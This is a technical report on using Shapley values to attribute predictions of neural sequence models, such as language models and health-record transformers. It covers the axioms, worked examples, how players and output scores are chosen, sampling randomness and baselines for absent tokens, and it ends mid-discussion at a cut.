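# Shapley values as attributions for neural sequence models, and the limits of reading them as causal importance

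## Shapley values and sequence models: the background

A Shapley value is one party's share of a total that several parties produced together. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of groups whose members gain by working together. Machine-learning researchers now use it to explain individual predictions. The total is the score that a model gives to one input, and the parties are pieces of that input, such as the words of a sentence or the entries in a medical record. Each piece receives an attribution, a number for how much it contributed to the score.

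*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) gives a simple example using FinBERT, a language model that judges the tone of financial text. FinBERT's score runs from −1 to 1 and is the probability of a positive tone minus the probability of a negative one. A sentence about a company that had reported strong earnings for the quarter scored 0.94, and a bland sentence about a company's financial statement scored −0.04. The Shapley values divide the 0.98 difference into 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter".

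Chen and Guo then replaced "strong" with "stable". The score fell only slightly, to 0.87, but the credit shifted considerably, with "stable" receiving 0.57 and "earnings" 0.34, even though the model and the word "earnings" were unchanged. "Stable" is vague on its own, and the score depends heavily on what is stable. Some of the credit therefore belongs to the two words jointly, and any method that gives each word a single number needs a rule for splitting it.

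### The formula

The vocabulary comes from game theory. A player is a unit that can receive credit, and N is the set of all n players. A coalition S is a subset of players that stays in the input while the rest count as absent. The value function v(S) gives the model's score when only the players in S are present, so v(N) is the ordinary score and v(∅) is the score with nothing present. An analyst can make a word absent by deleting it, masking it or replacing it with neutral wording, as Chen and Guo did, and the choice affects the Shapley values.

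Suppose the players enter one at a time. Each arrival changes the score by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), where i is the newcomer and S is the set of players already in. This is the newcomer's marginal contribution, and it depends on who came earlier. Any one order of arrival would be arbitrary, so the Shapley value averages over all n! of them:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i(\pi)\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i(\pi))\big]$$

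Here π is an order and P_i(π) is the set of players who come before i in it. Lloyd Shapley, the mathematician who devised the value, used this form to work out economic examples. In one, from *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967), each person owns one glove, a matched pair sells for a dollar, and an odd glove is worthless. Suppose one person owns a left glove and two own right gloves. The left-glove owner completes a pair unless she arrives first, so her value is two thirds of a dollar. A right-glove owner adds the dollar only by arriving directly after her and before the other right-glove owner. This happens in one of the six orders, so each right-glove owner gets a sixth of a dollar. In a competitive market, the right gloves would sell for nothing because they are in surplus.

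Many orders put the same players ahead of i. Collecting them gives the subset form, which is the one most papers print:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S precede i. Those members can be arranged in |S|! ways, and the players who follow i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways. The coalitions of each size therefore have a total weight of 1/n, however many there are. With ten players, the empty coalition has a weight of 1/10, while the 126 four-player coalitions that exclude i have a weight of 1/1260 each. The nearly empty and nearly full coalitions have the largest individual weights.

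The number of coalitions doubles with each extra player and exceeds a million at twenty players. Exact calculation is therefore practical only for short inputs, and software mostly uses approximations such as KernelSHAP.

### From dividing gains to explaining predictions

Shapley published the value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. Game theory at the time assumed that players could evaluate every prospect before them, but it had no general way to calculate what playing a game was worth to a player. Shapley derived such a number from three axioms, for games in which players cooperate and can transfer their gains freely. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied it to single predictions by classifiers in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. They objected to methods that hide one feature at a time and record the change. In "1 OR 1", for example,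 hiding either value alone leaves the result at 1, so by this test neither value matters. Considering all subsets of the values avoids this mistake. With both values hidden, the expected result is 3/4, and revealing either one raises it to 1, so each receives half of the gain, or 1/8. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that six existing explanation methods, three of them already based on Shapley's formula, all describe a prediction as a constant plus one number per input. They released software for their own version and named it SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations, a name that much of the later literature uses.

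### Four axioms and one rule

Averaging over orders might look like one convention among many. The argument for it is that no other rule has all of the following properties, which Chen and Guo state in this form:

- Completeness, or efficiency: the attributions sum to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: if adding i to a coalition always gives the same score as adding j to it, for every coalition that contains neither, then i and j receive equal values.
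- Null player, or dummy: a player that changes the score of no coalition receives zero.
- Linearity: the values for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the values for each, and scaling a value function scales the values with it.

Shapley needed only three axioms because his first, as stated in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, combines completeness and the null-player condition.

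Completeness follows from treating the players as arriving in order. Along any one order, their contributions sum to v(N) − v(∅), because each intermediate score is added once and subtracted once. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, point out that this cancellation works for every order separately, so any weighted average over orders is complete too. Unequal weights also preserve linearity and the null-player property, but they break symmetry.

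In Shapley's original games, v(∅) = 0 because an empty coalition earns nothing. But Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) observe in *llmSHAP* that an empty string is still a valid input to a language model, which produces some output for it. Completeness therefore requires the attributions to sum to the difference between the full input's score and the empty input's score.

The uniqueness result is easiest to follow if we split the value function into pieces, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko do. A single player's piece is what that player adds alone. A larger group's piece is whatever the group achieves beyond the pieces of all the smaller groups inside it. In a game that consists of only one such piece, the members of the group are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Outsiders are null players and get nothing, and completeness fixes the sum of the shares. By linearity, each player's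 share in the whole game is the sum of that player's shares in the pieces, so the shares are uniquely determined. Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove that these equal shares add up to Shapley's formula.

Linearity is probably the least compelling of the four to someone who wants a single prediction explained. Naudot and colleagues leave it out of their analysis because they never combine games. Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula using consistency instead of linearity. Consistency requires that an input's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the input's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition. They build on a theorem that the economist H. Peyton Young proved in 1985.

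However, the theorem applies only once someone has chosen the value function v. Two analysts who treat absent words differently have different value functions and therefore different sets of Shapley values, and both sets satisfy every axiom.

### A worked example

Take the tokens "not", "good" and "film" and a classifier whose score is positive for praise and negative for criticism. For illustration, let v(∅) = 0, v(not) = −1, v(good) = 2, v(film) = 0 and v(not, good) = −2. Adding "film" never changes anything, so the full input also scores −2. There are six orders of arrival:

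| Order | "not" adds | "good" adds | "film" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, good, film | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| not, film, good | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| film, not, good | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| good, not, film | −4 | +2 | 0 |
| good, film, not | −4 | +2 | 0 |
| film, good, not | −4 | +2 | 0 |
| **Average** | **−2.5** | **+0.5** | **0** |

Each row sums to −2, and so do the averages. Only the relative order of "not" and "good" affects the values in a row. Adding "not" lowers the score by 1 if "good" is absent and by 4, from 2 to −2, if "good" is already there.

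The subset form gives the same result. For "not", the possible coalitions are the empty one, {good}, {film} and {good, film}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3:

$$\tfrac13(-1)+\tfrac16(-4)+\tfrac16(-1)+\tfrac13(-4) = -2.5$$

The attributions also depend on how the input is divided into pieces. Alone, "not" is worth −1 and "good" is worth 2, which sum to 1. Together they score −2, so their interaction is −3. Shapley values split this equally, giving −1 − 1.5 = −2.5 to "not" and 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 to "good". The value for "good" is positive because it averages over contexts with and without "not", but in the sentence as written, "good" lowers the score by 1.

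Chen and Guo did the same arithmetic on a real classifier, a version of the language model BART that sorts texts into industry sectors. Their text described Upstart, a financial technology company, as a leading AI lending marketplace. With neither "AI" nor "lending" in the sentence, the model gave the technology sector a probability of 0.24. Adding "AI" alone raised this to 0.82, adding "lending" alone lowered it to 0.05, and adding both produced 0.56. "AI" therefore adds 0.58 if it comes first and 0.51 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, about 0.55. "Lending" subtracts 0.19 if it comes first and 0.26 if it comes second, which gives a value of about −0.22. For the finance sector, the values are −0.31 for "AI" and 0.48 for "lending". Because Shapley values are linear, an analyst who wants to know why the model favored technology over finance can subtract the finance values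 from the technology values, which gives about 0.86 for "AI" and −0.70 for "lending", without running the model again.

### Sequence models

A sequence model takes an ordered list as its input. For text, the items are tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model converts each one into a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, and their central operation is attention. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, give it as

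$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{D_k}}\right)V$$

Each position in the sequence has a query, a key and a value vector, and the matrices Q, K and V stack these vectors across positions. (These values are unrelated to Shapley values.) To update one position, the model takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position, which gives one score per position, and divides each score by the square root of D_k, the length of a key vector. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the result is the weighted average of the value vectors. Because the weights must sum to one, dropping a position from the average raises the weights on the others. A transformer performs several of these operations in parallel and repeats them over many layers, so a token can influence the output by many routes.

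Attention alone does not account for word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would give it the same set of vectors. Transformers therefore add position information to each token.

Transformers come in two main kinds, encoders and decoders. In an encoder, every position can draw on the whole input, which suits classification. FinBERT is an encoder. In a decoder, a causal mask limits each position to itself and earlier positions. ("Causal" here refers to the direction of time, not to cause and effect.) Decoders, such as the GPT models, generate text token by token. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. BART combines an encoder with a decoder.

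Tokens can also represent information from health records. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a GPT-type model trained on the records of 402,799 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British research cohort. Its tokens include diagnoses, sex and indicators of body mass, smoking and drinking. The model uses the person's age at each event instead of the usual position number, because two people with the same list of illnesses may have had them decades apart. It estimates which event comes next and how long until it occurs.

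Unlike text, a time series has measurements at each step, often several. A day of hourly readings of heart rate, blood pressure and temperature is a grid of 24 steps by three variables, or 72 numbers, and an analyst might want to assign credit to a single cell, a whole variable or a stretch of hours. Besides transformers, researchers use recurrent networks for such data, which process the steps in order and carry a summary of the past, called the hidden state, from each step to the next.

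### Effects on the model and effects in the world

Shmatko and colleagues used SHAP values to explain Delphi-2M's predictions. In one person's record, a series of digestive tract diagnoses raised the predicted risk of pancreatic cancer 19-fold. The cancer diagnosis then raised the predicted rate of death almost ten thousandfold.

Removing the digestive diagnoses from the record and running the model again shows how far the predicted risk falls. This is an effect on the model, meaning a change in its output when its input is altered. It doesn't show whether the patient would have been less likely to develop pancreatic cancer if the digestive diseases had never occurred, or if a doctor had cured them early. That would be an effect in the world, a change in the real outcome when the condition recorded in the input is itself different. Shmatko and colleagues caution against reading the dependencies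 in their model as causal relationships that medicine could use to change a person's future health.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, formalize the separation. They use one set of variables for an object's true features and another for the numbers that go into the algorithm. The two sets normally have the same values, but an experimenter can change the algorithm's inputs without changing the true features. The inputs cause the output in the sense that the program computes one from the other, whatever the causal relations outside the computer. Those relations may even run the opposite way, as when a model predicts a disease from symptoms that the disease causes.

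Graphs can represent causal relations in the world with an arrow from each cause to its effect. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) defines a confounder as a common cause of two variables, a collider as a common effect of them, and a mediator as a variable on the path from one to the other. Heskes and colleagues give examples of a mediator and a confounder. Season affects bicycle rentals partly through temperature, so temperature is a mediator between season and rentals. Season also affects both temperature and hotel bookings, so it is a confounder of those two. Hotels would be fuller on warm days even if temperature had no effect on bookings.

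Colliders are less intuitive. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of two unrelated diseases, either of which is enough to put a person in hospital. Among hospital patients, those with one disease are less likely to have the other, because the first already accounts for their admission. The diseases are independent in the population, and the association appears only when the analysis is restricted to patients.

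The do-operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, distinguishes setting a variable from observing it. E[Y | X = x] is the average of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, while E[Y | do(X = x)] is the average of Y when somebody sets X to x from outside. If Y is hotel bookings and X is temperature, the first average is high for a warm day because warm days mostly fall in summer. Heating the town artificially in January would change neither the season nor, in this example, the bookings. The same notation applies to a model, where X is a number in the input and Y is the output. An analyst can find the effect of do(X = x) by changing that number to x and running the model again.

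## Choosing the units that get credit and the output to be explained

Shapley's formula averages how much a number changes when an analyst alters the input and reruns the model. To apply it, the analyst must choose which parts of the input are the players and which number v gives, since the model doesn't determine either choice. For a chatbot's reply to a long prompt, the players might be tokens or paragraphs, and v might give the probability of one word in the reply or the similarity between two whole replies. Each combination of choices defines a separate game with its own Shapley values.

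### Units of text and time

Tokens are the most direct choice for a language model, since they are its input, but they can make poor explanations. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a programming prompt with a task description, a rule about case sensitivity and a definition of the vowels. Token attributions scatter the credit over many word fragments. If each requirement is treated as one player, a developer can see which requirements mattered. When a requirement gets almost no credit, either the model ignored it or the model would have met it without being told.

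Words, phrases and sentences are units of intermediate size. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) start with large units and then split only the most interesting sentences into phrases or words. They surveyed 88 machine-learning practitioners and found no significant preference between sentence-level and mixed-level explanations. For speech, *mllm-shap* (Muszyński, Pozorski and Ganzha, 2026) groups the short frames of an audio recording by the sounds they belong to, which also greatly reduces the computation.

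Players can also be parts of the model's output. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) divides the reward for a response among its tokens if the response is very short, and among its sentences if it is longer.

In a time series, the choice of players determines whether the explanation gives credit to variables, time steps, or both. If the players are variables, heart rate gets one value for the whole day, whereas if they are time steps, all the measurements taken at ten o'clock share one value. Treating each variable at each time step as a player keeps both kinds of detail, but there are many more players, and neighboring readings are usually similar. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) warn in *groupShapley* that strongly dependent inputs share their joint contribution, which leaves many small values that are hard to interpret.

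An analyst can also exclude some of the input from the game. Monteiro Paes and colleagues let users exclude punctuation, fixed template text or the question itself. If the excluded text stays in place in every run, v(∅) becomes the score with that text present, and the players' Shapley values sum to only what the players add to that score.

### Grouping changes the answer

An analyst generally can't get the value of a larger unit by adding up the values of the smaller units in it. Suppose v is 1 when a, b and c are all present and 0 otherwise. The last player to arrive adds the whole 1, and each player is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. If a and b are merged into one player, each of the two remaining players is last in half of the orders and gets 1/2. The merged player therefore gets less than the 2/3 that a and b received in total as separate players, and the value of c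 rises from 1/3 to 1/2 even though neither c nor the model has changed.

The same thing happens in a time series. Suppose an alarm outputs 1 only if heart rate is high at both 9:00 and 10:00 and blood pressure is low at 10:00. A normal reading replaces any absent one.

| Players | Attributions that are not zero |
|---|---|
| Cells | Heart rate at 9:00, 1/3; heart rate at 10:00, 1/3; blood pressure at 10:00, 1/3 |
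| Variables | Heart rate, 1/2; blood pressure, 1/2 |
| Time steps | 9:00, 1/2; 10:00, 1/2 |

Heart rate and blood pressure have equal Shapley values when the players are variables, but someone who adds up the values of the individual cells would conclude that heart rate mattered twice as much.

The difference arises because the Shapley value divides each group's piece of the score equally among its members, as in the uniqueness argument. Two players who share a piece with one outsider together get 2/3 of it, but they get only 1/2 once they are merged and count as one member. If a piece belongs to the two alone, they get all of it either way. In the earlier film example, "not" and "good" interact only with each other, so merging them gives −2, the sum of their separate values of −2.5 and 0.5.

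A negative piece has the opposite effect, because the merged player bears less of the loss. In Shapley's glove game, the two owners of right gloves have values of 1/6 each, or 1/3 together. If they merge, neither they nor the left-glove owner can make a pair without the other, so each side gets 1/2. *Merging and splitting in cooperative games* (Knudsen and Østerdal, 2005) shows that merging can raise or lower the merging players' total even in games where a player always adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it.

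*Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) compares the merged value with a "Union" value, which gives the group one member's share of every piece that involves any of its members. In the game with a, b and c, the Union value of the pair a and b is 1/3. So 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 are all defensible measures of how much a and b contributed together. An analyst who wants to divide a merged player's credit among its members can use the Owen value, which *Why Groups Matter* (2024) describes as applying the Shapley rule again inside the group. In this game, it gives a and b 1/4 each.

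Jullum and colleagues prove that the Shapley values of a group's members add up to the group's own value under two conditions. The model must be a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups must be statistically independent. Independence is necessary because their method fills in absent inputs according to the inputs that are present, so one group can carry information about another. A transformer is unlikely to meet the first condition, since attention mixes information from all positions. Jullum and colleagues recommend grouping inputs by meaning or by statistical dependence. They say there is no gold standard for grouping, and that explaining the same prediction with several groupings may help.

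### Probability or log odds

A classifier's output can be a probability p, the log odds log(p/(1−p)), or a yes-or-no decision. All three rank cases consistently, but their Shapley values can differ by more than a constant factor.

Whether two words interact depends partly on the scale used for the output. Suppose a model's log odds start at 0 and each of two words adds 2. In log odds, each word's Shapley value is 2 and there is no interaction. In probability, the first word added raises the output from 0.50 to 0.88, but the second raises it only to 0.98 because the curve flattens near 1. Each word's Shapley value is then 0.24, and the interaction is −0.28.

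*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) shows how attributions depend on the output being explained in logistic regression, a model in which the log odds are a weighted sum of the inputs. When the inputs are independent, an input's attribution in log odds is its weight times the difference between its value and its average, whatever the other inputs are. Attributions for the probability also depend on the other inputs and on how widely each one varies. Attributions for the decision can jump when a case crosses the threshold.

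Switching from log odds to probability can even change an attribution's sign. Suppose a case has average values for both inputs, the log odds at that point are 1, each weight is 1, and the inputs have standard deviations of 2 and 1. Both attributions in log odds are zero, but Kumar and Chandran's formulas for probability give about 0.07 and 0.02. These attributions must add up to the difference between the probability for this case, about 0.73, and the average probability over all cases, 0.64, which is lower again because the curve flattens. An input slightly below its average can therefore have a negative attribution in log odds and a positive one in probability.

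For some models, log odds are the natural scale. A naive Bayes classifier treats the inputs as independent within each class, so its log odds are a sum with one term per input. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves that, with two classes and a suitable reference distribution, the Shapley values equal these terms up to a shift that is the same for every individual. Transformers are not additive in log odds or in probability, and *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) notes that probabilities are often easier to communicate.

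When a model predicts probabilities for more than two classes, a gain for one class is a loss for others, because the probabilities must sum to one. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) argues that separate explanations for each class ignore this, and extends the Shapley value to explain all the probabilities together.

### Scores for generated text

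A generated answer is not a number, so the analyst has to turn it into one. If the model's probabilities are available, the usual choice is to keep the original answer and measure how probable it is under each altered prompt. The model generates nothing new. The software feeds it the original answer token by token and records the probability of each token:

$$v(S)=\log p(y_{1:T}\mid x_S)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x_S, y_{<t})$$

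Here x_S is the prompt with only the players in S present, y_{1:T} is the original answer of T tokens, and y_{<t} is the part of it before token t. The score is a sum over output tokens, so by linearity the attributions for each output token add up to the attributions for the whole answer. This would not hold if the score were the raw probability, because probabilities multiply along a sequence. *ContextCite* (2024) uses the log odds of the original answer rather than its log-probability, because log odds have no upper or lower limit and so suit the linear model that it fits. For a long answer the choice hardly matters, because the answer's probability p is tiny, so 1 − p is almost 1 and the log odds nearly equal the log-probability.

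An analyst who can't see the model's probabilities can instead generate a new answer for each coalition and measure its similarity to the original. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) represents each answer by its word counts, giving rarer words more weight, and compares answers by cosine similarity. This measures how much the wording changed, which may have little to do with meaning, since "take the drug" and "do not take the drug" share most of their words. The original answer also has the maximum similarity of 1 to itself, so removing a token from the full prompt can never raise the score. A similarity score shows only that the answer changed, whereas an attribution in log-probability can show that a word made the answer less likely.

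Horovicz and Goldshmidt tested their method by inserting random words into prompts. The original words scored 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones, but the gap was 0.017 even when they assigned importance at random. About half of the measured gap could therefore be noise.

The scores make different things additive:

| Score | The players have no interaction if each one |
|---|---|
| Probability | adds a fixed number of percentage points |
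| Log odds | multiplies the odds by a fixed factor |
| Log-probability of the original answer | multiplies its probability by a fixed factor |
| Similarity to the original answer | adds a fixed amount of similarity |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several of these scores on summarization and question answering. The rankings from log-probability clearly differed from those based on text similarity. Log-probability attributions also did best in a test that removed the top-ranked text and measured the effect with other scores, so the researchers recommend log-probability where it is available. Practitioners in their survey, however, thought that a similarity score based on the language model BERT explained the summaries more faithfully. The survey measured how convincing the explanations looked, so the removal test is better evidence about the model.

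All-or-nothing scores lose more information. *RepoShapley* (2026) divides credit among pieces of code that a system retrieves to help a model complete a program. A score of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise gives no credit to a piece that brings the model closer to the right completion but doesn't produce an exact match. Log-probability gives such a piece credit, and it performed best in the paper's comparison.

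The score may come from a different model than the one that wrote the answer. In *MaxShapley* (2025), a language model acting as judge rates how well each source supports each key point of an answer, and a coalition's score for a point is the highest rating among its sources. If two sources have ratings of 0.6 and 0.9, they split the first 0.6 equally and the higher-rated source gets the other 0.3, for values of 0.3 and 0.6. These are valid Shapley values for the judge's ratings of support, but they don't measure the sources' effects on the model that wrote the answer, because the method doesn't rerun that model without them.

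### When the output is also an input

A decoder's earlier output is part of its input for the next token, so the analyst has to decide whether the earlier output can receive credit.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, uses a translation request as an example. The prompt asks for "The dog is black" in French, and the model writes "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir" because they show that a French adjective is likely to come next. But the word in the prompt that accounts for the meaning of "noir" is "black". Nguyen argues that an attribution is not interpretable until the analyst has specified five things, which together make up an Attribution Contract:

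- The score is the number to divide up, such as the log-probability of "noir".
- The conditioning is whatever stays fixed. Fixed text remains in the input but cannot receive credit.
- The output is the target of the explanation, which could be "noir" or the whole French sentence.
- The process is the way the model generates text, for instance one token at a time.
- The eligible features are the parts that can receive credit, which in this report's terms are the players.

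Suppose the log-probability of "noir" is −9 with neither "black" nor the French words present, −7 with "black" alone, −4 with the French words alone and −1 with both. If both are players, "black" gets 2.5 and the French words get 5.5. If the French words stay fixed, "black" is the only player and gets the whole remaining gain of 3, which makes "noir" about 20 times more likely. Both results are correct Shapley values, but the first divides credit between the prompt and the model's own words, while the second measures the prompt's contribution with those words fixed. Nguyen calls it the self-attribution fallacy to use the first in place of the second and conclude, from the large share that the model's own words get, that the prompt mattered little.

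Someone who finds an invented fact in a summary may see most of the credit on the summary's preceding words and mistakenly conclude that the source document didn't contribute. To find out which passage of the document contributed, they would have to hold those words fixed and assign credit only to the document.

Nguyen measured the size of the problem on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, with 120 questions from a public dataset and answers of up to 16 tokens. When all of the text was eligible for credit, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution, ignoring signs. The question received 25%, and the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the question, received 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, many of which carry no content. Holding the generated text fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The new ranking had a rank correlation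 of 0.63 with the original, where 1 would mean the same order.

The choice of score had a similar effect on the attributions. Nguyen explained the same output tokens using the probability, the log-probability and the logit, which is the model's raw output for a token before softmax. The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62 with each other.

These experiments used Integrated Gradients, not Shapley values. Integrated Gradients moves the input in small steps from a baseline to its real value and adds up the model's sensitivity to each token. In theory the attributions sum to the change in score, but OLMoE routes tokens through different subnetworks as the input changes, which causes errors. In a test on 60 of the questions with 200 steps, the median gap between the summed attributions and the real change in score was 47% of that change. Exact Shapley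 values have no such gap because the intermediate terms cancel when they are summed, even if the model isn't smooth. The 29% and 25% therefore don't indicate what Shapley values would be on the same questions. The argument still applies to Shapley values because it concerns the choice of players and of what v measures, and a Shapley calculation requires both choices.

*Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) gives each retrieved document a Shapley value for each output token. The model's earlier output is part of the input but is not a player.

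Holding the earlier output fixed also leaves out part of the prompt's influence on "noir", the part that came from causing the model to write "Le chien est" first. The earlier output is a mediator of that influence. Explaining the whole sentence credits the prompt for each output word, but still keeps the original wording fixed. To include the effect of changed wording, the analyst has to let the model write a new answer for every coalition, which Nguyen treats as a different contract.

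### Random answers

Generating new answers also means that v(S) is no longer a single number. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers with different scores.

Naudot and colleagues show that the completeness axiom can fail if the software generates a new answer each time it computes v(S), because the intermediate scores may no longer cancel. With two players, v(a) is used once when a joins the empty coalition and again when b joins a. If the first draw is 0.6, the second is 0.8, and the other scores are stable, the sum of the Shapley values misses the correct total by half the difference, or 0.1.

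Their remedy is to generate one answer per coalition, store its score and reuse it wherever that coalition appears. The stored scores form an ordinary game, so its Shapley values satisfy all the axioms. Averaging several answers each time a coalition appears reduces the noise but doesn't restore exact completeness, because two averages for the same coalition can still differ. An analyst could combine the two methods by storing one average per coalition.

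Naudot and colleagues tried the methods on GPT-4.1 mini, set to low randomness. The prompts listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the likely disease. Each symptom was a player, and the score was how similar in meaning the new answer was to the original. Among the alternatives they tested, the stored version stayed closest to the version with new draws as the number of symptoms varied. This check is limited because the reference values were themselves random.

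The stored game describes one set of answers sampled from the model. A second set would produce different Shapley values, and they would be just as complete. Naudot and colleagues warn that storage can make the model look "less stochastic" than it is in use. For the same reason, the null-player axiom does not prevent a word with no influence on the model's distribution of answers from receiving credit by chance. The stored answers with and without the word are separate draws, so their scores will usually differ.

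To explain how the model behaves on average, v(S) should be the expected score for each coalition S. Shapley values are linear, so averaging them over many independently stored games approximates the values of this expected game. The values from one stored game are an unbiased estimate, but their error can't be judged from that game alone. Repeating the whole calculation would show the spread, but it requires generating another answer for every coalition. Scoring the original answer by its log-probability avoids this variation because the model doesn't choose any tokens. The values then explain why that particular answer was likely, even if the model would often have given another.

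## Removing part of a sequence

Shapley's formula needs a score v(S) for every coalition, including those with only one or two players. A trained model can't supply these scores directly because it needs a complete input and has no built-in way to handle a missing word or reading, so the analyst has to decide what the model receives instead. In the "not good film" example, v(good) could be the score of the word "good" alone, the score of "good" between two placeholder tokens, or the average score of many three-word texts with "good" in the middle.

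### Deleting, masking and blocking tokens

The simplest option is to delete the absent tokens and run the model on the rest. But later tokens then move to earlier positions, words that were apart become neighbors, and the tokenizer may split the shortened text differently. Deletion can also create false information. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains predictions from table rows written as text, gives the example of a record containing "Age: 50". Removing the "5" would leave "Age: 0", so the method removes each field name and its value together. Deletion suits event records better if the model places events by age, as Delphi-2M does, because the remaining events keep their ages. It doesn't work for single cells in a grid of hourly readings, because the model expects a number in every cell.

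Many implementations replace a removed token with a placeholder instead of deleting it because this keeps the length and positions fixed, according to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026). The placeholder can be a mask token, which marks the hidden words that models such as BERT learn to predict during pretraining. It can also be a padding token, which is normally used to bring short texts up to a common length. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which explains models that answer questions about images, replaces words of the question with padding. But a placeholder may not be neutral to the model. Many decoders were never trained with a mask token, and models usually ignore padding, so they have had little training in processing it as part of a sentence.

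In a transformer, the analyst can instead leave the token in place and stop the other positions from attending to it. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) uses this method because it avoids shifting positions and retokenizing the text. The blocked token gets an attention weight of zero, which raises the weights on the other tokens. The block must apply in every layer and at every position, or the token's information can still reach the output through other tokens' vectors. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models as an online service rarely give.

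The usual way to remove a numerical input is to replace it with zero or the mean. Zero is a poor choice for heart rate, because it means the heart has stopped. The mean is more plausible, but if a patient's blood pressure is exactly average, replacing it changes nothing. It then gets an attribution of zero, however heavily the model relies on blood pressure. For words, the replacement is made in the token's vector, and neither the zero vector nor the mean vector corresponds to any word.

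### Three value functions

A placeholder, a zero and a mean are all baselines, meaning fixed content that stands in for an absent player. Let x be the input to be explained, x′ the baseline, and S̄ the set of absent players. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, set out the baseline value function beside two others that draw the missing content from data:

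$$v_{\text{baseline}}(S)=f(x_S;\,x'_{\bar S})$$

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S;\,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

$$v_{\text{conditional}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

To estimate the marginal version, the analyst picks past cases at random, regardless of which values are present, copies their values into the absent positions, runs the model on each mixture and averages the outputs. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes the resulting Shapley values as an average of baseline Shapley values over randomly drawn baselines.

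The drawback is that the mixtures may be impossible. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) mentions teenage grandmothers, whom the procedure creates by combining one person's age with another's family. With text, the procedure would insert words from unrelated sentences, and few of the results would be grammatical.

The conditional version averages only over cases that agree with the values present. If the input includes "grandmother", the ages filled in are those of grandmothers. The conditional distribution is unknown, so the analyst has to model it. For text, a language model can generate words for the gaps. For tables, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models.

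Estimating v(S) by averaging only over matching cases in the raw data can fail completely. Sundararajan and Najmi consider an input whose every value is unique in the data. For any non-empty S, the only match is the input itself, so v(S) already equals the full score. The first value added therefore gets all the credit, and since each value comes first equally often, all receive the same attribution regardless of the model. Long texts come close to this, because other texts seldom share more than a few of their words in the same positions.

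When the inputs are statistically independent, the marginal and conditional versions are the same. Words in a sentence and successive readings from a patient are far from independent, so the choice between them matters for sequences. Many papers call the marginal version "interventional", which can be confusing because *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses that word for another method, which replaces the removed inputs according to a causal graph of the inputs.

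### A variable and its exact copy

Janzing and colleagues show the difference with the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores x₂. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ always equals x₁. The case to be explained is x₁ = x₂ = 1. The table adds a baseline of zero for comparison.

| | Baseline (0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(∅) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| v(x₁) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
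| v(x₂) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| v(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of x₁** | **1** | **1/2** | **1/4** |
| **Shapley value of x₂** | **0** | **0** | **1/4** |

The marginal and conditional columns differ only in v(x₂). In the marginal version, x₁ is still a coin toss when only x₂ is present, so the expected output stays at 1/2. In the conditional version, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises to 1. The two inputs then carry the same information and split the credit equally.

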